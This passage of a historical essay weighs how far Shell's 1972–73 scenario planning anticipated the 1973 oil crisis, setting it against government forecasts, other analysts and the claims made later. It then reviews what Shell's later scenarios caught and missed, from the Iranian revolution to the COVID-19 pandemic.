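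Wack considered the A family much more likely than the B family, in which the world somehow has enough energy. The planners wrote the B family to show managers what they would have to believe to carry on as before. In B1, about ten years of low economic growth hold demand down to the available supply. The planners thought this implausible because a boom was already starting and voters would not put up with the unemployment. In B2, everyone acts with great foresight and the world gets by. Wack admitted that the planners could not rationally justify B2, but they kept it because the worst does not always happen.

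B3, the "three miracles" scenario, depended on huge discoveries, cooperative producers, and no war or accident interrupting supply. Meeting 1985 demand would take 24 million barrels a day from Saudi Arabia, 13 million from Africa, and 6 million from Alaska and Canada.

Wack wrote only that the chance of finding enough oil in every province was very small. The exploration staff's estimate of 30% for each province gives an idea of how small. If the outcomes are independent, so that success in one province makes success in another no more or less likely, the chances multiply:

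- two provinces: 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9%
- three provinces: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%
- four provinces: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081, or 0.8%

The assumption that the provinces are independent is probably not quite true. Better seismic surveys would help explorers everywhere, and an exploration department that is too pessimistic about Alaska may also be too pessimistic about Africa. Suppose a technical advance has a 20% chance of happening, and each province's chance of success is 70% with it and 20% without it. Each province still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance of success in all three is now 0.2 × 0.7³ + 0.8 × 0.2³, or 7.5%. If the provinces always succeeded or failed together, it would be 30%.

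The calculation also assumes that every province must succeed, but a huge discovery in one might make up for disappointment in another. If success in any two of three independent provinces were enough, the chance would be about 22%.

If each of the other two miracles had a generous 50% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of the whole scenario would fall to about 0.7% with three independent provinces, 1.9% with the technical advance, and 5.4% if two provinces were enough. So the planners' conclusion does not depend much on the provinces being independent. Detail usually makes a story more persuasive than it should be, but the planners made a comfortable story less persuasive by listing everything it required.

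This was a good argument against B3, but it did not prove the A family right. It showed that one way of avoiding a crisis was improbable but left others open, and the planners rejected slow growth and muddling through with much less rigorous arguments.

### The papers of 1973

The planners wrote up the six scenarios in a book called *Scenarios for the 1973 Planning Cycle*. Turnbull says it circulated inside Shell in late 1972, while Jefferson dates it to January 1973. According to Jefferson, the planners expected breaks in the price and availability of oil before 1980 in all three A scenarios. Their highest price was $6.15 a barrel, more than twice what they had been able to imagine two years earlier for 1975.

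In May they followed it with a report on how changes in the oil market would affect the world economy, nicknamed the "Pink Book". Jefferson attributes most of its 38 pages to his colleague Guy Jillings. The Pink Book forecast that world oil demand would double by 1985 and described a "steady shift in power" towards the producers. It warned that consuming countries might fight one another for supplies, and recommended saving energy and developing other fuels. It presented a single scenario as a threat to the industrialised world and urged governments to pay attention, but acknowledged that the scenario was "an extreme assumption".

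Wack remembered more certainty than the Pink Book expresses. In his account, the planners concluded in 1973 that the disruption was predetermined. They did not know when it would come, how far prices would rise or how anyone would react, "but we knew it would happen". The Pink Book may have been cautious because it was written for governments, but Shell's planners still described the disruption as extreme five months before the crisis.

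Wack called the scenarios of 1973 "the Rapids", comparing Shell to a canoeist who hears white water around the bend. The planners dropped the B family and made the disruption their standard expectation. They added two "phantom" scenarios, which they considered illusions, in which the disruption arrived five or 15 years late. A new oil facility took roughly five years to bring into service and 15 to pay off. The phantoms helped managers estimate how much they would regret preparing for a shock that did not come. The planners also simulated a shock before, during and after an ordinary recession, and concluded that the economic damage could be far worse than people would otherwise have expected.

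The date of the Rapids is among the least certain details in the story. *Ghost in a Shell* says the planners started on them in 1971, but cites only one of Wack's 1985 articles and a Shell review from 1976. Jefferson writes that another planner, Gareth Price, came up with the name, and that it first appeared in the scenario book of October 1974. Wilkinson and Kupers mention two additional scenarios about a likely energy shortage, which came nine months after the January 1973 set. That would be October 1973, the month of the crisis. The planners may well have had the idea before the name, but the dated documents from before October 1973 contain only a serious warning, and the confident image of the rapids appears in them a year later.

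### How the scenarios compare with the crisis

War broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours on 6 October 1973. The table sets the A scenarios beside what followed.

| | A scenarios, 1972 | Crisis of 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying condition | Growing demand, no spare capacity, producers reluctant to expand | Much the same |
| Trigger | Renegotiation of the Tehran agreement | The Yom Kippur War |
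| Mechanism | Producers reach their limits or decline to expand, and charge more | Arab producers cut output and impose an embargo, and exporters raise prices |
| Date | By the end of 1975 | October 1973 |
| Highest price | $6.15 a barrel (book of January 1973) | About $11 a barrel |

The planners were most accurate about the underlying state of the oil market. They had identified who would hold power over it and why, and they understood that without spare capacity it could not absorb an accident. The lack of spare capacity probably explains much of why the cuts had such a large effect.

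Shell's planners were about two years off on the date, as Turnbull notes. Shell quotes a more flattering sentence from 1972, a warning of a sharp price rise that "may take place at any moment in the next few years". October 1973 fits that warning, but so would any date through 1976. In the same sentence, the planners attributed the rise to "increasing oil scarcity", but Wack later insisted that the cause was political and that there was no real shortage of oil.

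The planners correctly expected producers to restrict supply, but they were wrong about how. In the A scenarios, producers hold back because expanding production doesn't pay. In 1973, Arab governments cut existing production and used oil to punish countries for supporting Israel. A company prepared for a hard negotiation in 1975 would have had some of the right plans for a sudden embargo in 1973, but would not have known which countries would lose their supplies or that it had only months to get ready.

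The planners' largest numerical error was in the size of the price rise. According to Shell's history, oil went from about $2.50 to $11 within weeks, while Cabanes and colleagues report a rise from $4 to $16. Writers on this period use several measures of the oil price, which may explain the difference, but the price roughly quadrupled in both accounts. By Shell's figures, the most extreme scenario had a rise of $3.65, less than half the actual rise of $8.50.

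### Analysis and scenario writing

Most of what the planners got right came from adding up supply and demand and studying the producers' interests. By Wack's own account, Shell had reached the main conclusion in its Horizon Year studies before it adopted scenario planning. The later work on imports, reserves and absorptive capacity was careful analysis that an economist could have presented in an ordinary report. The 1967 scenarios may have helped by drawing attention to politics, but according to *Ghost in a Shell*, Shell began the exercise because of the rise of OPEC (the exporters' organisation) and the risk of restricted supply.

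Scenario writing did help the planners. In all the 1971 scenarios, Iran's reserves ran down quickly, whatever the planners assumed about growth or other fuels, and this helped convince them that Iran would change its policy. To write B3, they had to bring together assumptions that different departments had held separately. Someone could have done both with a table of figures and no story, but it seems nobody at Shell had.

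Otherwise the scenarios served mainly to persuade. Turnbull describes a retreat at a monastery in Lurs, France, where Wack and Newland deliberately frustrated Shell's executives for several days, hoping to change their minds. The crisis scenario interested the executives most and became the centre of the later work. It turned out to be the right one to emphasise, but their interest was not evidence that it was likely.

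Turning the analysis into a story may also have made the date look firmer than it was. The analysis showed that the market would become tight during the 1970s, but not when a break would come. The A scenarios needed a date, so the planners used the renegotiation already scheduled for 1975. They knew that a war, which has no scheduled date, could set off a crisis, since B3 depended on there being no war. But none of these accounts describes a scenario from before October 1973 that begins with a war.

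## Whether Shell foresaw more than others, and whether it acted

The war that Shell's planners left out was the danger governments had thought about most. Arab exporters had tried an oil embargo during their 1967 war with Israel, and European officials assumed that another war would probably bring another embargo. In *The Energy Crises of the 1970s* (Bösch and Graf 2014), the historian Nuno Luis Madureira uses British, French and Italian archives and published American records to examine whether anyone had come close to anticipating the 1973 crisis. He finds that governments had mostly prepared for a temporary loss of supply while expecting oil to stay cheap. Shell's planners, by contrast, expected expensive oil but not an embargo.

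### Stocks for an embargo, forecasts of cheap oil

Soon after Edward Heath became British prime minister in 1970, he asked officials how far the country could reduce its use of oil. A Ministry of Power paper from August 1971 compared the yearly cost of different ways to insure against an oil shortage. A new coal-fired power station would cost £3 to £4 for every ton of oil it replaced, and a nuclear one £2 to £3. Storing a ton of oil in tanks would cost about £3, while storing it in caverns, or keeping a stock of coal, would cost about £1. Heath's working party on oil security recommended bigger stocks, ideally enough to last a year. The officials settled for three months, and then found that the oil companies didn't want to pay for even that much.

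In December 1971, French planners wrote of the probability of a major crisis between 1975 and 1990, and recommended raising reserves from 35 days' consumption to 60. West Germany was aiming for about 90 days, and the United States and Japan for about half that. Nine months after the French planners wrote this, Wack presented Shell's A scenarios, in which the disruption came in 1975, the first year of the French range.

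British officials also hoped that large stocks would deter an embargo, because most exporters needed the income and couldn't hold out for long. The officials overlooked how far a cut in supply could raise the price. If exporters cut their sales by a quarter and the price doubles, their income rises by half (0.75 × 2 = 1.5). According to Madureira, Western analysts largely ignored this possibility. Shell's planners had come close to identifying it in their work on producers' incomes.

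Official price forecasts assumed much less disruption than the planning for embargoes did. Expert committees in government departments and state companies expected the oil price to rise roughly in line with inflation. Their worst case was a rise of 5% a year above inflation, which would about double the real price between 1971 and 1985 (1.05^14 ≈ 1.98). These forecasts put a barrel at $3 to $4.50 in 1985, in 1971 money. After the two oil shocks of the 1970s, OPEC's average price was about $10 in the same money. Shell's planners had done no better in January 1971, when their highest figure for 1985 was $3.50.

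Two respected experts encouraged this confidence. Morris Adelman, an academic economist, and Paul Frankel, an oil consultant who advised the American government, both expected the price to fall in the long run. Adelman argued that once exporting countries sold their own oil, instead of leaving that to the big companies, they would compete with one another and drive the price down. This was a reasonable expectation, since members of a cartel can usually gain by undercutting each other. But they need spare oil that they want to sell, and Shell's planners went through the exporters one by one and found hardly any that had it.

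Some officials had doubts too. Critics called this outlook the "rosy view", a phrase that appears in British papers from January 1972 and in the record of an OECD oil meeting that June. By 1973, planners at ENI, Italy's state oil company, had concluded that the producing countries' policies now drove the market.

### Who else expected a shock

Other oil companies also foresaw trouble. Jenny Andersson, in *Ghost in a Shell*, mentions a BP study that predicted OPEC would restrict supply. She dates it to 1967, but the same passage says the companies had just lost to OPEC in Tehran, which happened in 1971, so the date is doubtful. Either date is earlier than Shell's scenarios of September 1972. Turnbull writes that several companies warned governments about shortages, and that Erik Drake of BP told Heath that oil was becoming a political problem for governments.

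Art Kleiner, a business journalist and great admirer of Shell, writes in strategy+business' *The man who saw the future* (2003) that Wack and Newland knew in 1971 that change in the Arab world would soon destroy the old oil order. He adds that everybody in the oil industry knew it, but nobody was prepared to do anything. He probably overstates how many people knew, because he also says that most oil executives expected tensions in the Middle East to ease. But if he is even partly right, the planners' achievement was to make colleagues take a known danger seriously.

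The most useful comparison is with James Akins, who directed the office of fuels and energy at the US State Department, spoke fluent Arabic and knew Middle Eastern governments well. In April 1973 he published "The Oil Crisis: This Time the Wolf Is Here" in *Foreign Affairs*. Like Shell's planners, he argued that exporters were running out of uses for their income and would do better to leave oil in the ground. He also saw that more of their leaders wanted to conserve oil, and that American support for Israel was adding to the strain.

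Akins reached this conclusion from recent history and his own contacts, without writing scenarios. Shell's scenario book appeared at least three months before his article, but his case shows that a well-informed person could work out the main point by ordinary analysis. In Madureira's view, Akins and Shell's planners were alike in combining economics, international relations and business. He contrasts them with the CIA, where separate offices handled separate disciplines and rarely worked together. A later Senate inquiry blamed this arrangement for some of the agency's failures over the 1973 war. One advantage of writing a scenario is that it can make people combine what they know, though Akins did this on his own.

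The highest figure came from the British government. In May 1973, the Central Policy Review Staff, Heath's in-house think tank, described three possible rises in the oil price from $2.20 a barrel, which it called "EASY", "SCARCE" and "CRISIS".

| Forecaster | Date | Price per barrel |
|---|---|---|
| British and French official estimates | 1971–72 | $3 to $4.50 by 1985, in 1971 money |
| Shell's planners, upper limit | January 1971 | $2.75 by 1975, $3.50 by 1985 |
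| Shell's planners, highest scenario | January 1973 | $6.15 |
| James Akins | April 1973 | $5 by 1975, $7 to $8 by 1985 |
| Central Policy Review Staff, highest case | May 1973 | $9 |
| What happened | Winter of 1973–74 | About $11 |

Shell deserves some of the credit for the $9 figure. Victor Rothschild, who ran the think tank, had been Shell's research director, and several of his staff came from the company. Turnbull says the think tank's prices resembled those that David Barran, the chairman of Shell's British parent company, had given Heath in October 1971. If so, Barran was using higher numbers than his planners had put on paper, which would fit Jefferson's story that he privately gave Barran a guess of $10 to $12. Kleiner's claim that the planners were warning of $10 oil in 1972 and early 1973 has less support, because their January 1973 book gives no price above $6.15.

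Meanwhile, the British Treasury and the Department of Trade and Industry expected oil to get cheaper. The department still held that view in 1973, so Heath had two conflicting reports from his own government on whether the price would rise or fall.

### What stayed secret

Egypt made its main preparations for war between April and October 1972, while Shell's planners were finishing and presenting their scenarios. President Anwar Sadat hid the plan from most Arab leaders as well as from Israel. The army described its build-up as a training exercise, spread rumours that its equipment lacked spare parts, and had soldiers fish along the Suez Canal just before the attack. Several earlier deadlines had passed without an attack, so the Israelis had grown used to false alarms.

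Western analysts had listed a new Arab-Israeli war as a possible trigger, along with a Palestinian uprising, a Libyan embargo and fighting between Iran and Iraq. They didn't know that Egypt had decided to start a war, or that Saudi Arabia was helping to pay for it. They also expected any use of the oil weapon to be an embargo like the one in 1967. The 1973 embargo on particular countries was easy to evade, because traders could send those countries oil from elsewhere. The cuts in total production, which took about five million barrels a day off the market, did far more damage. Madureira cites a historian who traces the idea of cutting production to a study that Mahmoud Ruchdi, an engineer, wrote for Egypt's petroleum ministry. The study reached the Saudi oil minister in 1973.

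Shell's planners in London could not have read that secret study, so it would be unfair to blame them for missing what it contained. But some of the relevant facts were public. Libya had cut its output from 3.7 million barrels a day to 2.9 million within five months in 1970. Kuwait's parliament had begun a noisy debate about reserves in February 1972, which led to a law freezing production. A scenario writer could have combined deliberate cuts like these with the war that everyone considered possible. Scenarios are supposed to produce such combinations, but no surviving account suggests that anyone at Shell made this one.

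Akins and Shell's planners also made the same mistakes. Both thought a crisis would come whatever happened between Israel and its neighbours, so they gave little attention to war. Both underestimated the price rise and the recession and inflation that followed it, and both doubted that exporters could spend their new income quickly. Given Schelling's limit on imagination, one would expect such shared mistakes, at least among people working from similar information.

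### What Shell did before the crisis

According to Wack, Shell's top managers decided after his presentation in September 1972 to extend scenario planning to the central offices and the larger operating companies. They also agreed to advise the governments of oil-consuming countries informally about what was coming. Shell then asked its main refining and marketing companies to test their strategies against two of the crisis scenarios. The planners held long meetings with the next level of managers and thought they had won many of them over.

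Wack estimated that "no more than a third" of Shell's critical decision centres were really acting on the scenarios and preparing for a crisis. He doesn't explain how he counted, or which centres he considered critical. He also had some reason to choose a low number, since he used it to explain why the planners had to redesign their scenarios in 1973. He gives no figure for how many managers acted on the new version before October, and says only that the events of that month "soon made them believers", which an embargo would have done without any scenarios.

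Still, if a third of Shell really was preparing for a supply crisis while most of its rivals were doing nothing, Shell had an advantage. But nobody seems to have made a similar estimate for Exxon or BP, so it is impossible to tell whether Shell had one.

The most common claim is that Shell saved money by investing less in refineries and tankers that it would soon not need. The planners did give this advice. They told the refining side that it was about to become a low-growth industry, so growth in demand would no longer make up for building too much. But Wack says many executives were reluctant to slow the expansion of refineries or the building of tankers during the boom of 1972 and early 1973. In his account of those years, he names no refinery or tanker order that Shell cancelled. strategy+business credits the company with adopting "commonsense, mundane frugalities" before the crisis,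 again without examples. Shell may well have cut some projects, but this will remain unconfirmed until someone finds the investment papers.

Shell's diversification is much better documented. Turnbull lists investments in uranium enrichment, nuclear reprocessing, South African coal mines and the Billiton mining group, and dates this policy to Newland's first warnings in 1967. Davidson, the former head of planning, later said that the work of Newland and his colleagues led directly to Shell's investments in coal and nuclear power.

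In 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf's nuclear business, which had designed a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor. This is the clearest case of the planners influencing what Shell bought. Jefferson connects the purchase to their view that expensive oil would make nuclear power and coal more attractive. The planners were right that oil would become expensive, but Shell later decided that it could not build the reactor profitably at realistic prices, and Gulf bought back Shell's share in 1981. Some people had pointed out in 1971 that nuclear plants took a very long time to build.

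Wack also says that Shell gave its national companies more independence because the shock would affect each country differently, and that this helped the company adjust faster. That is plausible, but Shell was already more decentralised than its rivals, and Fosbrook traces some of that decentralisation to the diversification of the 1960s.

Wack wrote that the planners' simulations led Shell to prepare for a much worse economic decline than it would otherwise have expected. His colleague Jefferson's account conflicts with this. When Jefferson became chief economist in January 1974, he thought the growth and inflation estimates then circulating were too optimistic, and he says the damage was worse than Shell's operating companies had expected. Both accounts could be right if the simulations weren't shared outside the planning department, but in that case they didn't prepare many people.

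### Warning the governments

Shell's warnings to governments are easier to check because they left records outside the company. In September 1971, Rothschild told one of Heath's ministers that a Shell forecast was "dynamite". On 5 October, he and Barran, Shell's chairman, warned the prime minister of a major world energy crisis. The minutes record that they expected it "between ten and twenty-five years from now", or between 1981 and 1996. They foresaw the right kind of crisis, but it came two years later, in October 1973, at least eight years earlier than they expected.

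This meeting took place 11 months before Wack's famous presentation, so the presentation cannot have caused it. Jefferson says Barran discussed some of the early scenario work with Heath. But Barran had worked in the Middle East and had been worrying about oil prices for some time, so he might have gone to see Heath anyway.

Heath took the warning seriously enough to want a second opinion, but he did not act on it. Rothschild followed up in November with a paper recommending more coal, more nuclear power and faster development of North Sea oil. Heath shelved it because he feared it would confuse ministers, who were waiting for the Department of Trade and Industry's own study. In spring 1972 he let the think tank write a rival report, which it finished in May 1973. In it, the think tank advised the government to stop closing coal mines and to build power stations that could burn either coal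 or oil.

The think tank also assigned Ian Read, an employee on loan from Shell, to study how Britain could save energy. Heath wanted the results by September 1973. Read's November draft, written during the embargo, concluded that conservation offered "no solution to the immediate crisis". On 6 December, Davidson went to Whitehall to explain Shell's ideas. He later recalled that the head of the civil service slept through most of his talk.

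Wack thought the planners had failed to influence governments, and concluded before the crisis that governments would react only after it happened. Turnbull sees more influence, because the think tank used scenarios and some of Shell's ideas about energy prices survived in British policy. But this influence came mainly through former and seconded Shell employees, and it did little to prepare Britain for the crisis of October 1973.

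The warnings also served Shell's interests. Turnbull argues that the company wanted governments to save energy and develop other fuels partly so that they would not regulate or nationalise its business. Andersson's *Ghost in a Shell* goes further and treats the scenarios as tools of influence, which Shell used to try to convince its own managers, Western governments and the public that multinational oil companies still had an important role. The warning was largely true despite these motives. But if Andersson is right, Shell's planners had an incentive to dwell on dangers that made the company look necessary, so the scenarios they chose are not a neutral sample of those they could imagine.

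### Profits and their other causes

In the popular story, Shell got rich. According to strategy+business, *Forbes* called Shell the "Ugly Sister" of the big oil companies in the late 1960s because its finances were weak, but Shell later became one of the industry's two leaders, along with Exxon. Kleiner gives the energy crisis scenarios much of the credit.

Other explanations are at least as good. Oil companies in general made spectacular profits after the price rise, which they could have done without foreseeing it. Shell also found the huge Brent oil field in the North Sea in 1971. Turnbull links this discovery to exploration spending that Shell's diversification made possible, so the planners may deserve a little credit. But Shell made the discovery in partnership with Esso, which belonged to Exxon, so the two companies that did best shared one of the decade's most valuable finds. Exxon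 had also been a client of Kahn's Hudson Institute, so it isn't an example of a company that knew nothing about scenarios.

Luck could also explain Shell's rise. The industry's big companies were known as the "Seven Sisters", and one chosen at random had a two in seven chance, or about 29%, of ending up in the top two. If real foresight would have raised Shell's chance to 60%, someone who initially thought it equally likely that the scenarios had helped or made no difference should now put the chance that they helped at 0.6 / (0.6 + 2/7), or about 68%. This is some evidence that the scenarios helped, but one company's success in one decade can't provide much more, and the other explanations for that success weaken it further.

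The accounts that praise Shell don't compare the 1972 construction plans of Shell and its rivals with what each company had built by 1975, or find out why each changed its plans. A historian would need to do both to improve on these accounts.

### How the story spread

Shell's staff at first described their scenarios modestly. Hans DuMoulin and John Eyre, who worked on energy economics at the company, published an article in 1979 that treated scenarios as a way to cope with uncertainty about supply and demand. The *Harvard Business Review* had rejected it. In 1980 the journal published an article on the oil market by André Bénard, a Shell managing director, that recommended scenarios over forecasts. Fosbrook points out that neither article mentions Wack.

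Napier Collyns, a colleague of Wack's from the scenario team, helped arrange the publication of Wack's two articles in the same magazine in 1985. Shell's success was good advertising for Global Business Network, a consultancy that Collyns, the former Shell planner Peter Schwartz and others founded in 1987 to sell scenario planning to large companies.

Then Harriet Rubin, an editor at Doubleday, needed a story for a new business magazine, and Collyns suggested Wack as the subject. Rubin assigned it to Kleiner, whose 1989 article presented Wack as a heretic who had changed corporate planning, and drew attention to Wack's interest in Eastern mysticism. The magazine didn't last, but Global Business Network, of which Kleiner was a member, reprinted the article and gave it to its clients.

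The same story later appeared in three successful management books, *The Fifth Discipline* (1990), *The Art of the Long View* (1991) and *The Living Company* (1997), each under a different author's name. According to Fosbrook, Kleiner worked as a ghostwriter on all three, and two of the named authors were former Shell planners. The books therefore give the story less support than three independent sources would.

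This history explains why the story became famous and why it came to centre on one man. It doesn't prove the story false, since the scenario book of January 1973 exists regardless of what anyone wrote about it in 1989. Kleiner's later article is also more critical than its title suggests. He admits that Shell often ignored its scenarios and that most companies find it hard to base decisions on them.

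### What the historians disagree about

Fosbrook doubts that anyone has shown a direct connection between the scenarios and Shell's strategy or profits. Turnbull welcomes this scepticism but replies that Wack's papers show his forecasts influenced the company. They are partly arguing about different things, because Fosbrook is mainly concerned with Shell's business decisions and financial success, while Turnbull's best evidence is about what Shell told the British government.

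Turnbull is right that the planners' work had effects. Shell warned governments and invested in other fuels, and Davidson said the planners' work led directly to some of those investments. But the diversification began with Newland, several years before Wack joined the London team, so it is better evidence that Shell's planning department had influence than that Wack or the 1972 scenarios did. Fosbrook is right about the profits but goes too far in saying historians have established that the scenarios played no specific role in anticipating the oil crises. The planners described a serious disruption in writing and told managers it was the most likely outcome.

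Insiders are divided too. Jefferson considers Shell's ability to think about alternative futures "a huge advantage", despite his complaints about the economic estimates and the nuclear purchase. Wilkinson and Kupers, whom Fosbrook quotes, call the evidence for a direct link between the scenarios and strategy "circumstantial, at best", and say the scenarios were never meant to produce explicit strategy. They also report that many people elsewhere in Shell thought the scenarios were a distraction that had wasted a lot of money, and that the company nearly abolished them at least three times. That would be surprising if the scenarios had obviously made Shell rich in 1973.

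### A verdict on 1973

The six questions for judging an apparent success give a mixed result.

1. *Did someone record the idea before the event?* Yes. The planners' books of 1973 are good evidence, though the confident image of "the rapids" appears in dated documents only after the crisis.
2. *Was it specific?* Partly. The planners named the actors and explained why producers would hold back oil. They were two years off on the date and wrong about the trigger, and their highest price was far too low.
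3. *To whom was it new?* It was new to many of Shell's managers and contradicted most official forecasts. It was not new to Akins, and people at BP and other oil companies had seen at least part of it.
4. *Did the exercise produce the idea?* Mostly not. The planners had worked out the main argument through ordinary analysis, and Akins reached it without scenarios. Writing scenarios helped them bring the pieces together and present them.
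5. *Did anyone act on it?* Some people did. Shell warned governments and bought into other fuels, and perhaps a third of its decision centres were preparing. The claim that it cut back on refineries in time lacks documents.
6. *How many misses and false alarms stand beside it?* The planners expected producers to limit output, but they missed the war, the use of production cuts as a weapon in it, and the depth of the recession. They also expected too much of nuclear power. In their favour, they said which scenarios they believed, so they could have been plainly wrong.

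Shell's planners understood the oil market of 1973 better than most governments did, which was a real achievement. A fair number of specialists seem to have already known about the danger they described, but Shell's planners worked out why it was so hard to avoid and persuaded some of the people who ran the company to take it seriously. How much money this made for Shell is unknown.

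## What Shell's later scenarios caught and missed

Shell's partial success in 1973 could owe a lot to luck, but Shell kept writing scenarios. In its anniversary history, Shell claims that they helped it anticipate a second oil shock in 1979 and the collapse of the Soviet Union. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell*, by two Shell economists and a co-author, adds the fall in the oil price in the mid-1980s. The later scenarios also left out important events.

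### Iran in 1979

In June 1978, Shell's planners issued a book of scenarios for the next five years. Jefferson, who was on the team, says it included a political "accident", such as a coup in Saudi Arabia or Iran. The Shah of Iran fled seven months later, and the loss of Iranian oil set off the second oil shock. The warning was fairly specific, though a mass uprising brought down the Shah, not a coup.

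Jefferson says the idea began as a hunch he had on a flight in March 1976, but he cites no document from that year, so the date rests on his memory. By his account, only one colleague on the scenario team, Hans DuMoulin, agreed with him, and most of the others resisted the idea. A vaguer version reached print in the 1978 passage, which he calls the beginning of a "leak" to a wider audience. If he is right, the idea came from one planner and not from writing scenarios. Outsiders had some of the same evidence, from reports of unrest in Abadan and elsewhere in Iran.

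Jefferson also thinks that Wack and Newland, the two most senior planners, took too little notice of instability in the Middle East, and he calls them "incorrigible optimists". His criticism may come from old grudges, but he describes nothing that Shell did about Iran before the revolution.

### The falling oil price

In November 1979, Shell's European organisation, where Jefferson by then worked, issued a scenario called "Hard Times". In it, the oil price rises sharply, eventually falls, and then recovers a little. Shell's central planners issued their own "Hard Times" in March 1981. That year, senior managers wanted a case for expanding Shell's refineries, and Jefferson says he used the European scenario to talk the refining planners out of it. This is the clearest example of a later scenario changing a decision, although it relies on Jefferson's account of his own role.

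In a more famous story, Shell sold its surplus oil stocks in 1981 while its rivals hoarded, after Iraq had attacked Iran. Jefferson had spent the previous two years appraising short-term oil supplies and prices for Shell in Europe, but he doesn't mention a sale. Nor do the economists in *Three Decades*. The story may be true, but supporting it would require trading records and a dated scenario. Shell also would not have needed special foresight to sell. According to *Chapter 34*, from a Penn State course, the International Energy Agency was urging companies not to panic-buy.

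The oil price collapsed at the end of 1985. According to *Three Decades*, Shell's planners had included a possible sharp fall in both their 1982 and 1984 scenarios. In the "Next Wave" scenario, oil could drop to $18 a barrel by 1986 or 1987. Brent crude averaged about $28 in 1985, $14 in 1986 and $18 in 1987, so this is among Shell's most precise successes.

The planners were less accurate about the cause. They saw tight credit and the growing American budget deficit as a key driver. The National's *Thanks to stronger oil demand 2013 will not mirror 1986* describes more direct causes. World oil consumption fell by 10% between 1979 and 1983, while producers outside OPEC pumped more. OPEC's share of the market shrank from half in 1973–74 to barely a quarter by 1985. Anyone who followed the industry could have seen much of this happening.

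Jefferson counts the price collapse as a failure, because Shell didn't focus on it "in good time". He and the economists could both be right, since a planner can include a figure in one of several scenarios without persuading anyone to prepare for it. Other writers have exaggerated the success. *Leveraging Strategic Foresight to Advance Worker Safety, Health, and Well-Being* credits scenarios about scarce, expensive oil with preparing Shell for the oil bust of the 1980s, when oil was plentiful and cheap.

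### The Soviet Union

In 1982, Shell's planners wrote a scenario for the communist economies called "Devolution", in which Central and Eastern Europe gradually open up because they need technology and consumer goods. The planners also speculated about how long the Soviet Union would last. By 2005, the economists were listing the Soviet collapse among the changes that Shell had anticipated, but the gradual opening in the scenario was much milder than the end of the Soviet state in 1991. The dissident Andrei Amalrik had already asked, in an essay published in 1970, whether the Soviet Union would last until 1984.

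Shell says it opened refineries in Eastern Europe and closed or sold some in Western Europe. It doesn't name the refineries or give dates, so readers can't tell whether managers acted on the scenario or responded only after the borders had opened.

### Carbon dioxide

Climate change is the most serious omission. In *Ghost in a Shell*, Andersson reports that the scenario archive in Oxford contains almost nothing about the environmental effects of burning fossil fuels. She concludes that Shell's planners did not use scenarios to discuss carbon dioxide until the late 1980s, about twenty years after their first exercise. They did write about environmentalists, but mainly as people who might obstruct projects or raise their cost.

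Others at Shell knew about the problem. Jefferson says the company helped pay for a scientific workshop on the carbon cycle in 1977. DeSmog's *Lost Decade* (2023) describes documents from the 1970s and early 1980s showing that Shell knew more about the greenhouse effect than it admitted in public. In a 1981 film, the company presented coal as the one fuel plentiful and versatile enough to carry the world safely into the next century. The scenario planners had little excuse for overlooking the problem, since they could have learned about it from colleagues.

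According to Andersson, the archive doesn't establish whether Shell tried to dismiss early warnings of climate change. It is also missing a confidential report on the greenhouse effect that Shell circulated in May 1988. Jefferson dates the first version of this report to November 1985, and he describes a scenario book that Shell's British company issued in October 1986, with a whole section on weather and climate change. At least some planners were therefore writing about the subject slightly earlier than the archive suggests, and older papers may exist elsewhere.

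Once the planners took up the subject, they made one excellent prediction. Their 1992 scenario "New Frontiers" correctly had solar and other renewable power becoming cheaper than fossil fuels in many places by 2020. But in a 2001 scenario, "Dynamics as Usual", solar power stalls in niche markets. Shell also did not stick with the opportunity its planners had described in 1992. It dropped wind, solar and hydropower in favour of biofuels, according to a 2009 *Guardian* headline that Jefferson quotes.

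### Brent Spar and Nigeria

Two disputes damaged Shell's reputation in 1995. Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage buoy, in the Atlantic, but dropped the plan after Greenpeace activists occupied the buoy and European drivers boycotted Shell's petrol stations. In November, Nigeria's military government hanged the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight other men from Ogoniland, in the Niger Delta, where Saro-Wiwa had led protests against Shell's pollution. Critics around the world accused Shell of doing too little to save them.

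A planning paper from July 1979, which Andersson found in the archive, comes closest to a warning. The planners wrote that public opposition was limiting what managers could do, and recommended involving local people early in large projects. In her reading, they wanted to calm protests more than to prevent environmental damage. The planners had also identified the Niger Delta as a promising place to look for oil.

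So they knew that drilling could provoke protests and that Shell might do more of it in the Delta. Neither Andersson nor Jefferson describes a scenario that combined the two, or one in which customers boycott Shell over the disposal of old equipment. The paper was a sensible general warning, but a manager in 1995 couldn't have learned from it where to expect trouble. Campaigners do target oil companies in "People Power", a scenario Shell's planners wrote in 1998.

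### The recession and the pandemic

In 2008, Shell published two energy scenarios, "Scramble" and "Blueprints", which ran to 2050. Millett (2011), in *Thinking long-term*, points out that Shell had not anticipated the record oil prices of 2008, the recession that followed, or BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. The planners chose to describe the world in 2015, 2020 and then every ten years, so they could easily miss a short crisis between those dates.

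According to Millett, Shell also wrote a private scenario called "Recession & Recovery", which influenced its decisions in 2009 and 2010. This scenario may have helped Shell cope with a crisis it already knew about. *Signals & Signposts*, Shell's update to its 2008 scenarios, maintained that they "remain a credible vision", but they were so broad that it is hard to imagine what could have discredited them within three years.

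Shell also claims that this update highlighted conditions that made the Arab Spring more likely. The publication date matters because protesters toppled the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt in January and February 2011. Shell's anniversary history dates the update to late 2010 in one chapter and 2011 in another. Millett dates it to February 2011 and includes upheavals in Arab countries among the events that scenarios cannot anticipate.

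*An oil giant predicted future warming — but missed the virus* (Hiar, 2020) reports that Shell's scenarios missed the COVID-19 pandemic. Shell's latest public scenario, "Sky", came out in 2018 and focused on climate change. Hiar reports that the planners had once produced six or seven scenarios at a time but gradually cut the number to one. Shell lost nearly half its market value between January and July 2020.

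Shell's chief executive, Ben van Beurden, said the company had a pandemic "very clearly in our risk matrix" but that its economic effects were always going to be hard to assess. If so, Shell had already identified the danger and was surprised by how far demand for oil fell. Shell did not tell Hiar whether its scenario team had considered a pandemic.

Anna Zalik, a professor of environmental studies, argues that publishing such a scenario would have been against Shell's interests because it might have scared investors. That is possible, but Shell was willing to publish some bad news about its main product: in "Sky", oil demand peaks in the 2020s. The team's focus on climate change explains the omission at least as well.

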